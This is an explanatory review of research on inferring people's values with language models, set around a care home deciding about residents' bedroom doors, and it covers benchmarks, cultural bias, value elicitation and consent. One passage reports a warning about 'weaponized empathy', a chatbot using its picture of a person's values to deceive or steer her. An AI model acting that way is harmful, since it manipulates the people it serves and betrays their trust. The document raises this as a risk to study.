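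The public sent Delphi more than four million queries, and its failures soon spread on social media. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that visitors could easily get racist, sexist or pro-genocidal verdicts. Delphi labelled spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children okay, but spending $15 billion wasteful. In an example from Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?*, it labelled becoming a robot bad but becoming a cyborg acceptable. Within days the institute added a disclaimer, and soon afterwards it required visitors to accept terms and conditions.

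Delphi's verdicts also mix different kinds of judgement, as *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) points out, and this is a less conspicuous problem for anyone trying to identify values. One verdict was that drinking soy milk with a soy allergy is "bad", and another was that a Mormon shouldn't drink coffee. The first is about health and the second about religious rules, but neither names the value behind it.

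The researchers' later assessment was more cautious. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, Nature Machine Intelligence, 2025) describes Delphi as predicting the judgements of US participants, mainly educated white crowd workers. Delphi correctly classed greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek as normal in France and rude in Vietnam, but it also classed eating with the left hand as normal in India, where many people find it offensive. The paper concludes that Delphi is not ready to guide everyday moral decisions and recommends combining crowd judgements with explicit principles of justice.

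They also tested Delphi on 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property", and counted every disagreement as bias. Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of the statements overall and with 6.1% of those about groups defined by wealth or class. When they changed "have" to "should have", the overall figure fell to 0.2%. Some of the original disagreements may therefore have described the world rather than judged it. North Koreans, for example, can't freely leave their country. A carer who asks what a community thinks about closed doors faces the same ambiguity, because the answer may describe what people did or what they approved of.

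### Moral judgements without human labels

Jiang and colleagues concluded from the low scores of ordinary models that models need to be taught morality explicitly. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) tested whether base models had already learned morality from their training text.

They used an algorithm called Internal Coherence Maximization. It takes a set of claims, such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice", and gives a few of them random labels, true or false. It then labels more claims and revises earlier labels, looking for a set that fits together. The score for a set of labels is

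Σ log P(label of a claim | the claim and all the other labelled claims) − a penalty for contradictions

where the base model supplies the probabilities P. Suppose there are ten claims without contradictions. If the model can predict each label from the other nine with a probability of 0.9, the score is 10 × log 0.9, or about −1.1. If the labels follow no clear pattern and the probability is only 0.6, the score is about −5.1. The algorithm keeps the first set.

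All four models in the study reached at least 81% on a sample of the Norm Bank. On ETHICS, a collection of moral scenarios grouped by type of reasoning, the gains varied:

| Type of judgement | Model | Asked directly | With the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | Llama 3.1 8B | 65% | 86% |
| Common sense | Mistral 7B | 67% | 96% |
| Utilitarian (which outcome is more pleasant) | Llama 3.1 8B | 52% | 60% |
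| Utilitarian | Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 82% |

On the human rights statements from the Delphi study, errors fell from 12.0% for base models to 4.1%. Training a model on its own labels worked about as well as training it on human labels.

These results are good evidence that base models contain a lot of information about everyday moral judgements, because the researchers added no human labels and no later training by a developer. But the benchmarks determine whose judgements these are. The Norm Bank comes mainly from Americans, and the annotators for ETHICS lived in the United States, Canada and Britain. ETHICS also excludes scenarios on which annotators disagreed, where values are most likely to conflict.

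Both benchmarks were public years before developers trained these models, so some of the answers may have been in the training text. Alizadeh and colleagues' main analysis doesn't test for this. Their score is also higher when labels follow one consistent idea, whichever idea that is. If Polish and American manners differ, labels based on either could be consistent, and the model's labels would probably follow whichever is more common in the training text.

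### Whose answers come out

The World Values Survey, which asks people around the world about religion, family, politics and trust, makes it possible to check a model against many countries at once. In 2023, Mohammad Atari and colleagues compared GPT's answers with the survey's and found that the further a country was culturally from the United States, the less its people's answers resembled the model's. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes another early comparison, in which five GPT models gave answers close to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Stating a nationality in the prompt brought the later models' answers closer to those of people in 71–81% of countries.

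Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer models in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026). They put 101 survey questions to each model in the local languages of 13 countries, and measured how far each answer was from the survey results on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the average improvement over the same model's answers in English with no country mentioned. A negative number means the answers were further from the survey results.

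| Model | Local language only | "I am from …" | "Answer as if you are from …" | "How do you think someone from … would answer?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Asking in the local language hardly helped. Asking for a forecast was the most effective approach for three of the four models, but even GPT-5.4's gap shrank by only about a fifth, from 0.343 to 0.270. Part of the remaining gap is unavoidable because each model gave one answer per question. If 60% of a country says yes and 40% says no, the best single answer is still 0.4 away.

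The forecasts improved most for countries such as Jordan, Egypt and India, where people's answers differ from the models' usual ones in obvious ways, above all on religion. They improved little for Britain, Canada and the United States, and Qwen's got worse. Trust in institutions was hard to forecast everywhere. GPT-5.4, for example, missed the unusually high trust in China. A model might therefore correctly forecast that a Polish family in the 1950s was Catholic but still be a poor guide to its less obvious views, such as those on bedroom doors.

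*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) found that the language of the question can significantly steer models towards a country's opinions. Wedgwood and colleagues also found that the language changed the answers, but on average it did not move them towards the right country. Until someone explains why the findings differ, asking the question in Polish is worth trying, but we can't assume it will bring the answers closer to Polish opinion.

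The wording of the question matters too. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) changed survey questions from "Do you feel" to "Does the average person feel" so that models would answer them. This turns a question about someone's own view into one about other people's views. The answers can differ widely, as they did among the Saudi husbands, and a model trained on what people say in public might reproduce the husbands' mistaken beliefs about one another.

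An accurate average can also hide disagreement. For example, the morals that models drew from novels varied less between languages than the morals people drew. To measure this effect in survey answers, Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, asked models to answer as particular survey participants from 12 countries, describing each participant in about 60 words. She divided the standard deviation of the models' answers by that of the real answers, so a ratio of 1 would mean that both varied equally.

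The base version of Llama 3.1 70B scored 1.22, meaning its answers were slightly too varied. Instruction tuning lowered the score to 0.59 and raised accuracy by only about one percentage point. Ziaei also tried raising the randomness of the output on two models, but this barely helped. Training on the survey itself produced the most accurate model, at 57.9%, but the spread of its answers was half that of real people overall. It was only 11% of the real spread for Nigeria, compared with 70–87% for the Western countries.

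Ziaei's test used only six questions, and some of the base model's variety may be noise. Still, GPT-4o predicted participants' answers correctly only 52.8% of the time, and none of the other ten models did better without extra training on the survey. Giving every participant the most common answer to each question would have been right 52.6% of the time.

### When models have written part of the record

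People now use language models to write letters, speeches and job applications, so an analyst who uses a model to study recent writing may partly be studying the output of other models. Suppose 40% of the letters that families write to the care home mention independence, as do 70% of the letters a chatbot drafts for them. If families start using the chatbot for three letters in ten, the share becomes

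0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 70% = 49%

although nobody's values have changed. If a developer trains the next model on such letters, it may learn that families care more about independence than they do, and write that into more letters.

Models already learn from one another in this way. In Bhatia and colleagues' experiment, language models wrote both sets of sample answers, and the researchers attribute the rise in neutral answers to GPT-3.5's tendency to avoid taking a position. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) says that davinci-002, an old OpenAI model, was the last model not trained on text from earlier models. If that is right, two current models may agree about a culture because both learned from a third model's text.

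A letter drafted by a chatbot can still reflect the sender's values. A daughter who reads the draft, agrees with it and signs it has endorsed it to some extent. People may also come to hold values they first met in such texts, and the texts are then part of their culture. The home can ask families how they wrote their letters and analyse the chatbot-drafted ones separately.

Sources from before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 are much less likely to contain a chatbot's writing, and the 1956 novel and the hospital's night book certainly contain none. But a model's summary of these sources can still add values that aren't in the original, as GPT-3's summaries did, so the home should keep the original passage next to any summary.

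### Which jobs to give a model

A model is most useful where somebody can easily check its work. The home could ask it for twenty values that might matter to the three residents when a carer opens their doors at night. If it suggests modesty, or not wanting to be a burden, a carer can ask Irena about both, and a bad suggestion leads only to one unnecessary question. The model can also search the night book for passages about doors and screens for a person to read. It can miss things in both tasks, so the home shouldn't rely on it alone to suggest values or search the book.

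When a language model estimates how a group ranks its values, a wrong ranking looks just as plausible as a right one. To justify using a model for this, researchers would have to record its predictions of how members of the group will answer questions before asking them, preferably with new questions that can't be in its training text. The predictions would have to be more accurate than guessing that everyone gives the most common answer, reproduce the disagreements within the group, and stay much the same when the questions are reworded.

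More information about each person might help. Ziaei cites a 2024 study in which models worked from two-hour interviews with participants. The models matched the participants' survey answers 85% as accurately as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. But a carer who had spent two hours talking with Irena could have asked her about the door.

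## Combining the evidence and checking it with the people concerned

Suppose a care home's door log shows that residents close their doors on most nights when they have a choice, while an old hospital's night book records that patients slept with the ward doors open and seldom objected. Averaging the two would suggest a moderate concern for privacy, which neither source supports.

### Checks to make before averaging

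The home should first check whether the sources describe the same people. Most residents were never patients at the hospital, so the night book is weak evidence about them.

When two sources seem to disagree about what someone values, the next step is to check whether they describe different settings. A woman recovering from an operation may want a nurse within earshot and still close her bedroom door at home, so both sources could be right about her.

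The sources may also support different kinds of claim. What people do, want, approve of and think others approve of can all differ. In the Saudi survey, 4% of wives worked outside the home, husbands guessed that 57% of other husbands supported women doing so, and 82% supported it themselves. Averaging these figures would give 48%, which isn't an estimate of anything.

If two sources pass all three checks and still disagree, either one of them is wrong or the residents are divided, and the home needs to find out which.

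### Counting the same evidence twice

Sources that agree can mislead too, if they all repeat one original. This is easy to see using odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Even odds are 1, and odds of 3 mean a probability of 3/4. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by how many times more probable that evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

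Suppose the home starts from even odds that most residents rank privacy above safety. Observation on the corridor doubles the odds. The home has also found two more novels like the one from 1956, and each of the three novels multiplies the odds by 1.5.

| How the novels are related | Calculation | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of one another | 1 × 2 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 | 6.75 | 87% |
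| All repeat one source | 1 × 2 × 1.5 | 3 | 75% |
| All describe people unlike the residents | 1 × 2 | 2 | 67% |

The second row would apply if two of the novelists had copied their boarding house from the first novelist's book. Novels by one author, or from one publisher's series, probably belong between the first two rows. One sign of copying is the same unusual incident or phrase appearing in all three novels.

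The multipliers are judgements, so it's worth varying them. If each novel deserved only 1.2, three independent novels would give 78%.

Now suppose the home asks residents in private, and most of them put safety first. If that result is four times as probable when the claim is false as when it is true, it divides the odds of the claim by four, and the probability falls from 75% to 43%. Provided the residents answered frankly, their answers outweigh the evidence from the corridor and the novels combined.

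### Choices that conflict with reasons

People's choices can also conflict with the reasons they give for them. In *Estimating Value Preferences in a Hybrid Participatory System* (2022), Siebert, Liscio and colleagues proposed giving priority to the reasons. They relied on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who argues that people who value something treat it as a reason when deciding what to do. In their example, Alice shares a photo of her conference talk because she wants recognition, although she also values privacy. We would expect her to bring up privacy when friends discuss careless use of social media. If she never treated it as relevant, she probably wouldn't value it.

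Stated reasons are weaker evidence for values that people take for granted. But they are often the best evidence available, because behaviour alone fits too many explanations.

The researchers used the energy consultation in Súdwest-Fryslân, in which 1,376 people divided 100 points among six policies and could explain each choice. Four annotators labelled the values in 3,229 written reasons. The estimates covered the five most common values.

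The method estimates a person's priorities from their choices alone. It counts a value as relevant to a policy if at least 20 of all the reasons given for that policy mention the value. Each value's score is the total number of points the person gave to the policies it is relevant to.

If the resulting ranking puts an unmentioned value above one the person mentioned, the method stops counting the unmentioned value for that policy and recalculates the scores. It also compares the reasons a person gave for different policies. Finally, it breaks ties in favour of values the person mentioned.

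Suppose a participant gives 70 points to letting the municipality take the lead and 30 to generating energy in a few large sites. She gives a written reason only for the first policy, saying that somebody has to be in charge.

| Value | Score from choices | Score after using her reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 100 | 30 |
| Nature and landscape | 100 | 30 |
| Leadership | 70 | 70 (first, after breaking the tie) |
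| Cooperation | 70 | 70 |
| Self-determination | 70 | 70 |

Leadership rises to the top, as it should. But self-determination now ranks above nature, although she mentioned neither and wants the municipality to take charge. This happens because the rule lowers only values that ranked above the one she mentioned, and values that started level with it keep their points, so the top of such a ranking is more trustworthy than the rest.

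To test the methods, two evaluators who knew the consultation read people's choices and reasons and judged which of two values each person put first. The follow-up study, *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024), reports that the combined method matched the evaluators 2.64 times as well as choices alone did, compared with 3.31 times in the original paper. Using only the reasons worked almost as well as combining them with the choices.

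The method that used choices alone was a weak baseline. Cost-effectiveness was relevant to all six policies, so this method ranked it first or joint first for every participant, whatever they chose. The two evaluators also disagreed on 147 of their 269 shared comparisons (kappa = 0.247), and the 2.64 is based on the 122 where they agreed. Because the evaluators had read the same reasons that the software used, their judgements can't show whether the participants would have agreed.

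Liscio and colleagues then proposed first questioning the people whose two rankings differ most. If the conflict arose because software misread someone's reason, she can correct the mistake. If her choices really don't fit her reasons, she can reconsider her choice or explain it further.

They tested this on the finished survey, using the annotators' labels in place of participants' answers. Software trained on the labels of the most conflicted people did no better than software trained on those of people chosen at random.

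One likely reason the method tended to select people who had written little is the way it measures conflict. It adds 2 for every pair of values that the two rankings put in opposite orders, and 1 for every pair that only one ranking leaves tied. Suppose someone's choices rank all five values without ties, and her one written reason mentions the value at the top. The two rankings never contradict each other, but the second leaves the other four values tied. Those four values form six pairs, so the distance is 6, compared with an average of 8 in the survey. A care home with few hours for interviews could count only the reversed pairs, and start with the resident who says she loves company but closes her door every evening.

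### Amber and the group

In their 2023 overview, Liscio and colleagues use a fictional citizen, Amber, to show how to trace the cause of a wrong value estimate. Amber takes part in an online discussion of Covid-19 rules. Her estimated value system is very different from the group's, so her software agent investigates the difference.

Suppose the estimate puts Amber's concern for safety far above everyone else's because she voted against reopening restaurants. The mistake could have occurred at any of the three steps of identification, estimation and aggregation:

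| Where the mistake is | What may have happened | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The list of values | She objected because kitchen staff had no say, and the list has no entry for fairness to workers | Ask why she voted as she did, and see whether any entry fits |
| The reading of her behaviour | The software misread a comment she wrote in a minority language | Show her the comment and the label |
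| The summary of the group | Half the group shares her view, but the average hides this | Look at everyone's estimates separately |

The third mistake is easy to miss because Amber's own estimate is correct. If 50 people give safety a weight of 0.9 and 50 give it 0.1, the group's average is 0.5. Amber's 0.9 then looks unusual, although half the group shares it and nobody holds the average view. Reporting the two groups separately would solve this.

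The agent should ask about a particular vote rather than about safety in general. Amber may also turn out to be unusual, in which case the estimate should stay as it is, and she has at least had a chance to think about why she differs.

### Asking which value is wiser

Amber's agent starts with an estimate and asks her to check it. In 2024, *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* introduced Moral Graph Elicitation, a method that asks people from the start. The researchers tried it with 500 Americans, chosen to represent the country by age, sex and political affiliation.

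Each participant chose one of three divisive questions that a user might ask a chatbot: one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent who can't get a ten-year-old to do his homework, and one about what weapons the rioters of 6 January used. A chatbot based on GPT-4 then asked the participant what should matter in the answer. If a participant gave a slogan, such as "abortion is murder", the chatbot asked about choices they had made and what they had attended to when making them.

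The result was a values card with a title, a short summary and a list of things to pay attention to. Cards can distinguish values that share a name. For one person, honesty may mean admitting how weak the evidence is, while for another it may mean speaking from the heart when it feels risky. In the trial, 97% of participants arrived at a card.

Participants next read short stories in which someone moved from one value to another, and said whether that person had become wiser. "Wiser" meant that the new value clarified what was important about the old one, or balanced it with something else that mattered. When most participants said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The finished moral graph had 85 values and 100 arrows.

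The researchers used PageRank, the method Google developed to rank web pages, to find the wisest values. Each arrow points from one value to another that people judged wiser, and it counts for more if other arrows point to the value it comes from. For example, if people judge A wiser than B and D wiser than A, the votes for A also raise D's score. "Informed autonomy", a value from a woman who had considered an abortion, rose to the top under PageRank but fell slightly under a simple count of votes. The researchers take this as evidence that the method can find expertise without choosing experts in advance, though it is one value in one debate.

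Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought the graph was fair even if their own value hadn't come out as the wisest. The figures are impressive for a discussion that included abortion, but they measure satisfaction, and people can be satisfied with a card that describes them badly.

GPT-4 may also have influenced the result at every stage, because it interviewed participants and wrote both the cards and the stories. The researchers had designed the stories to make each move look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that the method is susceptible to the model's biases. A fairer test would show some participants the same pair of values with a story that moves in the opposite direction. If they also approved of that move, the arrow's direction would depend on the story they were shown.

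Participants approved of cards written for their own question 38.2% of the time and of cards written for the other two questions 38.3% of the time. The researchers conclude that the values carry over to new situations, but the result could also mean that the cards are so general that they suit almost any question. That would be a drawback for anyone looking for context-specific values.

The method resisted slogans from well-meaning participants, but the researchers didn't test it against people trying to manipulate it. A vote about which value is wiser also doesn't estimate anyone's value system, because someone may agree that patience is wiser than strictness and still be strict with her son every evening.

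Joe Edelman, one of the researchers, later developed the underlying idea of value in *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), which extends it from AI systems to institutions. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024) takes a different approach, which is closer to what the care home needs because it focuses on what a value means in practice. In one of its studies, 21 people watched a simulated farm worker pick apples and said whether it was behaving respectfully, and why. A language model guessed what each person was basing the judgement on, such as whether the worker stayed in its own orchard, and suggested other things to consider, such as stealing apples or clearing up rubbish. The person could then correct the guess.

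People's definitions of respect varied widely, and the system captured them significantly more accurately than simpler methods did. The same was true in a nine-person study of self-driving cars. The suggestions may give people ideas they didn't already have, so an interviewer who uses this method should write down each person's first answer before suggesting anything.

### Recognising oneself in a chatbot's portrait

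People can also judge a complete portrait of their values. In *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), 20 people chatted casually with a chatbot for a month, writing about 159 messages each on average. In a two-hour interview, each person then examined what a language model had inferred about their values from those messages.

The model first showed participants a map of the topics they had talked about, with evidence from the chats and its estimate of how they felt about each one. It then tried to answer questions as they would. Finally, it explained the values it had inferred, and the researchers compared its predicted answers to Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire with the participants' own.

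The match was moderate. The model overestimated self-direction and underestimated tradition, possibly because people tell a chatbot about their plans and decisions but seldom mention customs they take for granted. Participants liked seeing themselves from outside and noticing new connections. They objected when the model made too much of a passing remark, missed a cultural nuance or described a type of person instead of them. When it spoke for them, they cared whether the opinion was right and whether the model expressed it as strongly as they would have.

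By the end, 13 of the 20 participants were convinced that AI can understand human values. This is weak evidence that it can. In 1949, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave every student in a class the same personality sketch but told each of them that it was their own. On average, they rated its accuracy above 4 out of 5. A care home could guard against this effect by showing residents an invented profile alongside their own and asking which one fits better.

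Yun and colleagues also warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a chatbot uses its apparent understanding of someone's values to deceive or misdirect them. A more accurate profile can do more harm if it is misused. For example, an assistant that knew how much a resident hated being a burden could easily persuade her to leave her door open.

### Similar answers, different priorities

Correcting an assistant's answers won't necessarily correct its picture of someone's values. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, October 2026) introduced Re3Culture, a collection of answers from over 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Participants chose situations they considered realistic, important in their culture and likely to divide cultures. For each one, they ranked the values that mattered, wrote an answer and listed responses to avoid. They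 did this once from their own point of view and once based on what they believed their community expected.

In one example, a participant from Singapore and one from China both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation. The participant from Singapore cared most about whether information was accurate and verifiable, while the one from China cared most about social harm and public order, so they would probably disagree about a true report that caused a panic.

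The example shows that this can happen, but not how often. In another test, a language model judged 95.3% of answers consistent with the writer's ranked values, and 84.5% consistent when the researchers swapped the top two values. Most answers therefore fitted either order, so an analyst could seldom have recovered the ranking from the answers alone.

Yao and colleagues used each person's answers to a general Schwartz questionnaire to predict which of two values that person would rank higher in a particular situation. The predictions were right about 53% of the time, hardly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Using a language model to translate the situation-specific values into Schwartz's ten probably lost some information. Even so, priorities clearly varied by topic. On average, conformity ranked above self-direction in questions about law and rights, and far below it in questions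 about personal life choices.

Answers also depend on who is asked, since differences between demographic groups within a culture were almost as large as those between cultures (0.306 against 0.354 on the researchers' scale). For the care home, this is a reason to ask Irena, Marek and Zofia separately, and to ask each of them about the door as well as about privacy in general.

### Testing the estimate

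An estimate of someone's values should predict choices that were not used to produce it. The home could estimate a resident's priorities from her first 20 free nights and predict the next ten. But if she closes her door on 93% of nights, anyone who always predicts "closed" will usually be right without knowing anything about her values.

A better test uses nights on which the possible reasons lead to different choices. Suppose the home isn't sure why she closes her door. It can write down what each explanation predicts and wait for a night when staff dim the corridor lights or the neighbour who wanders is away:

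| Main reason for closing the door | Lights dimmed, neighbour present | Lights on, neighbour away |
|---|---|---|
| The light keeps her awake | Open | Closed |
| The neighbour may come in | Closed | Open |
| She doesn't want passers-by to see in | Closed | Closed |
| Habit | Closed | Closed |

The evidence from these nights doesn't distinguish between the last two rows, so the home would still have to ask her. The home should write down its predictions beforehand, because almost any result is easy to explain afterwards.

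The resident should also be able to correct her own profile. Showing her each conclusion with its evidence helps, since she may dispute a fact ("the carer shut it"), an interpretation ("I meant the light") or a ranking ("I'd rather be safe"). The home should keep both the old version and the new one and see which better predicts her later choices. If the old one does, she may have given the answer she thought staff wanted or described how she would like to be. Either way, the home should talk to her again before overruling her.

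Estimates also go out of date. The home could check each profile after the first month, then twice a year, and whenever something important changes, such as a resident's health or room.

### Knowing when to stop

The home can stop extending its list of values when new reasons no longer change it, a point that qualitative researchers call saturation. If a share *q* of all reasons concerns values missing from the list, the chance that none of *n* independent reasons concerns one is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. After 20 reasons in a row without a new value, *q* could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. After 60, the limit is about 5%.

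This assumes the reasons come from a random sample of everyone concerned. Sixty reasons from the four most talkative residents would be weak evidence of what the other sixteen think, so the home should check separately for residents, night staff and families. Residents who can't give reasons need a different check, such as watching for distress when a carer opens or closes the door.

The assistant can stop estimating sooner if every reasonable ranking of a person's values leads to the same advice. For example, a resident may want her door closed whether privacy, rest or autonomy comes first. The assistant should start asking again when the rankings would lead to different advice. Liscio and colleagues add that the decision to stop should depend on whether the people concerned accept the results, and on how much time and effort the process requires of them.

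### Consent and false answers

Liscio and colleagues argue that people must consent to having their values inferred and have a way to challenge the results. A resident who agreed to a door sensor in case she fell hasn't agreed to a profile of her values. Liscio and colleagues also cite the political theorist Hanna Pitkin, for whom consent requires both permission and a fit with the person's values. On her view, a resident who hates being watched would not have consented just by signing the admission form.

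A care home should explain what it wants to infer about a resident, which records it will use, and who will see the result. The resident should be able to refuse without getting worse care, and to have her profile deleted later. She also decides whether her daughter can read it. If a resident has dementia, a relative or legal representative may have to give permission, but staff should still stop if the questions seem to upset her.

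Some people who consent will give false answers. A resident who minds an open door may say she doesn't if the carer who opens it is the one asking. Having someone else ask would help. For a sensitive question about the whole corridor, the home could use a list experiment like the one in Saudi Arabia, though 20 residents are too few for a reliable figure.

Others may exaggerate to get their way, and the damage depends on how the home combines the answers. Suppose ten residents each give privacy a weight between 0.4 and 0.6, except that one whose true weight is 0.6 claims 1.0. The average rises by only 0.04. But if the home chooses the weight that keeps its largest distance from any resident's answer as small as possible, the result moves from 0.5 to 0.7. Liscio and colleagues warn that this second rule, which is meant to protect minorities, is especially sensitive to a single false report.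 The home can recalculate the result with each resident left out in turn, and talk to anyone whose answer changes it a lot.

Letting each resident decide about her own door can also remove the reason to exaggerate. If one rule applies to every door, a resident who wants hers closed gains by overstating how much she cares.
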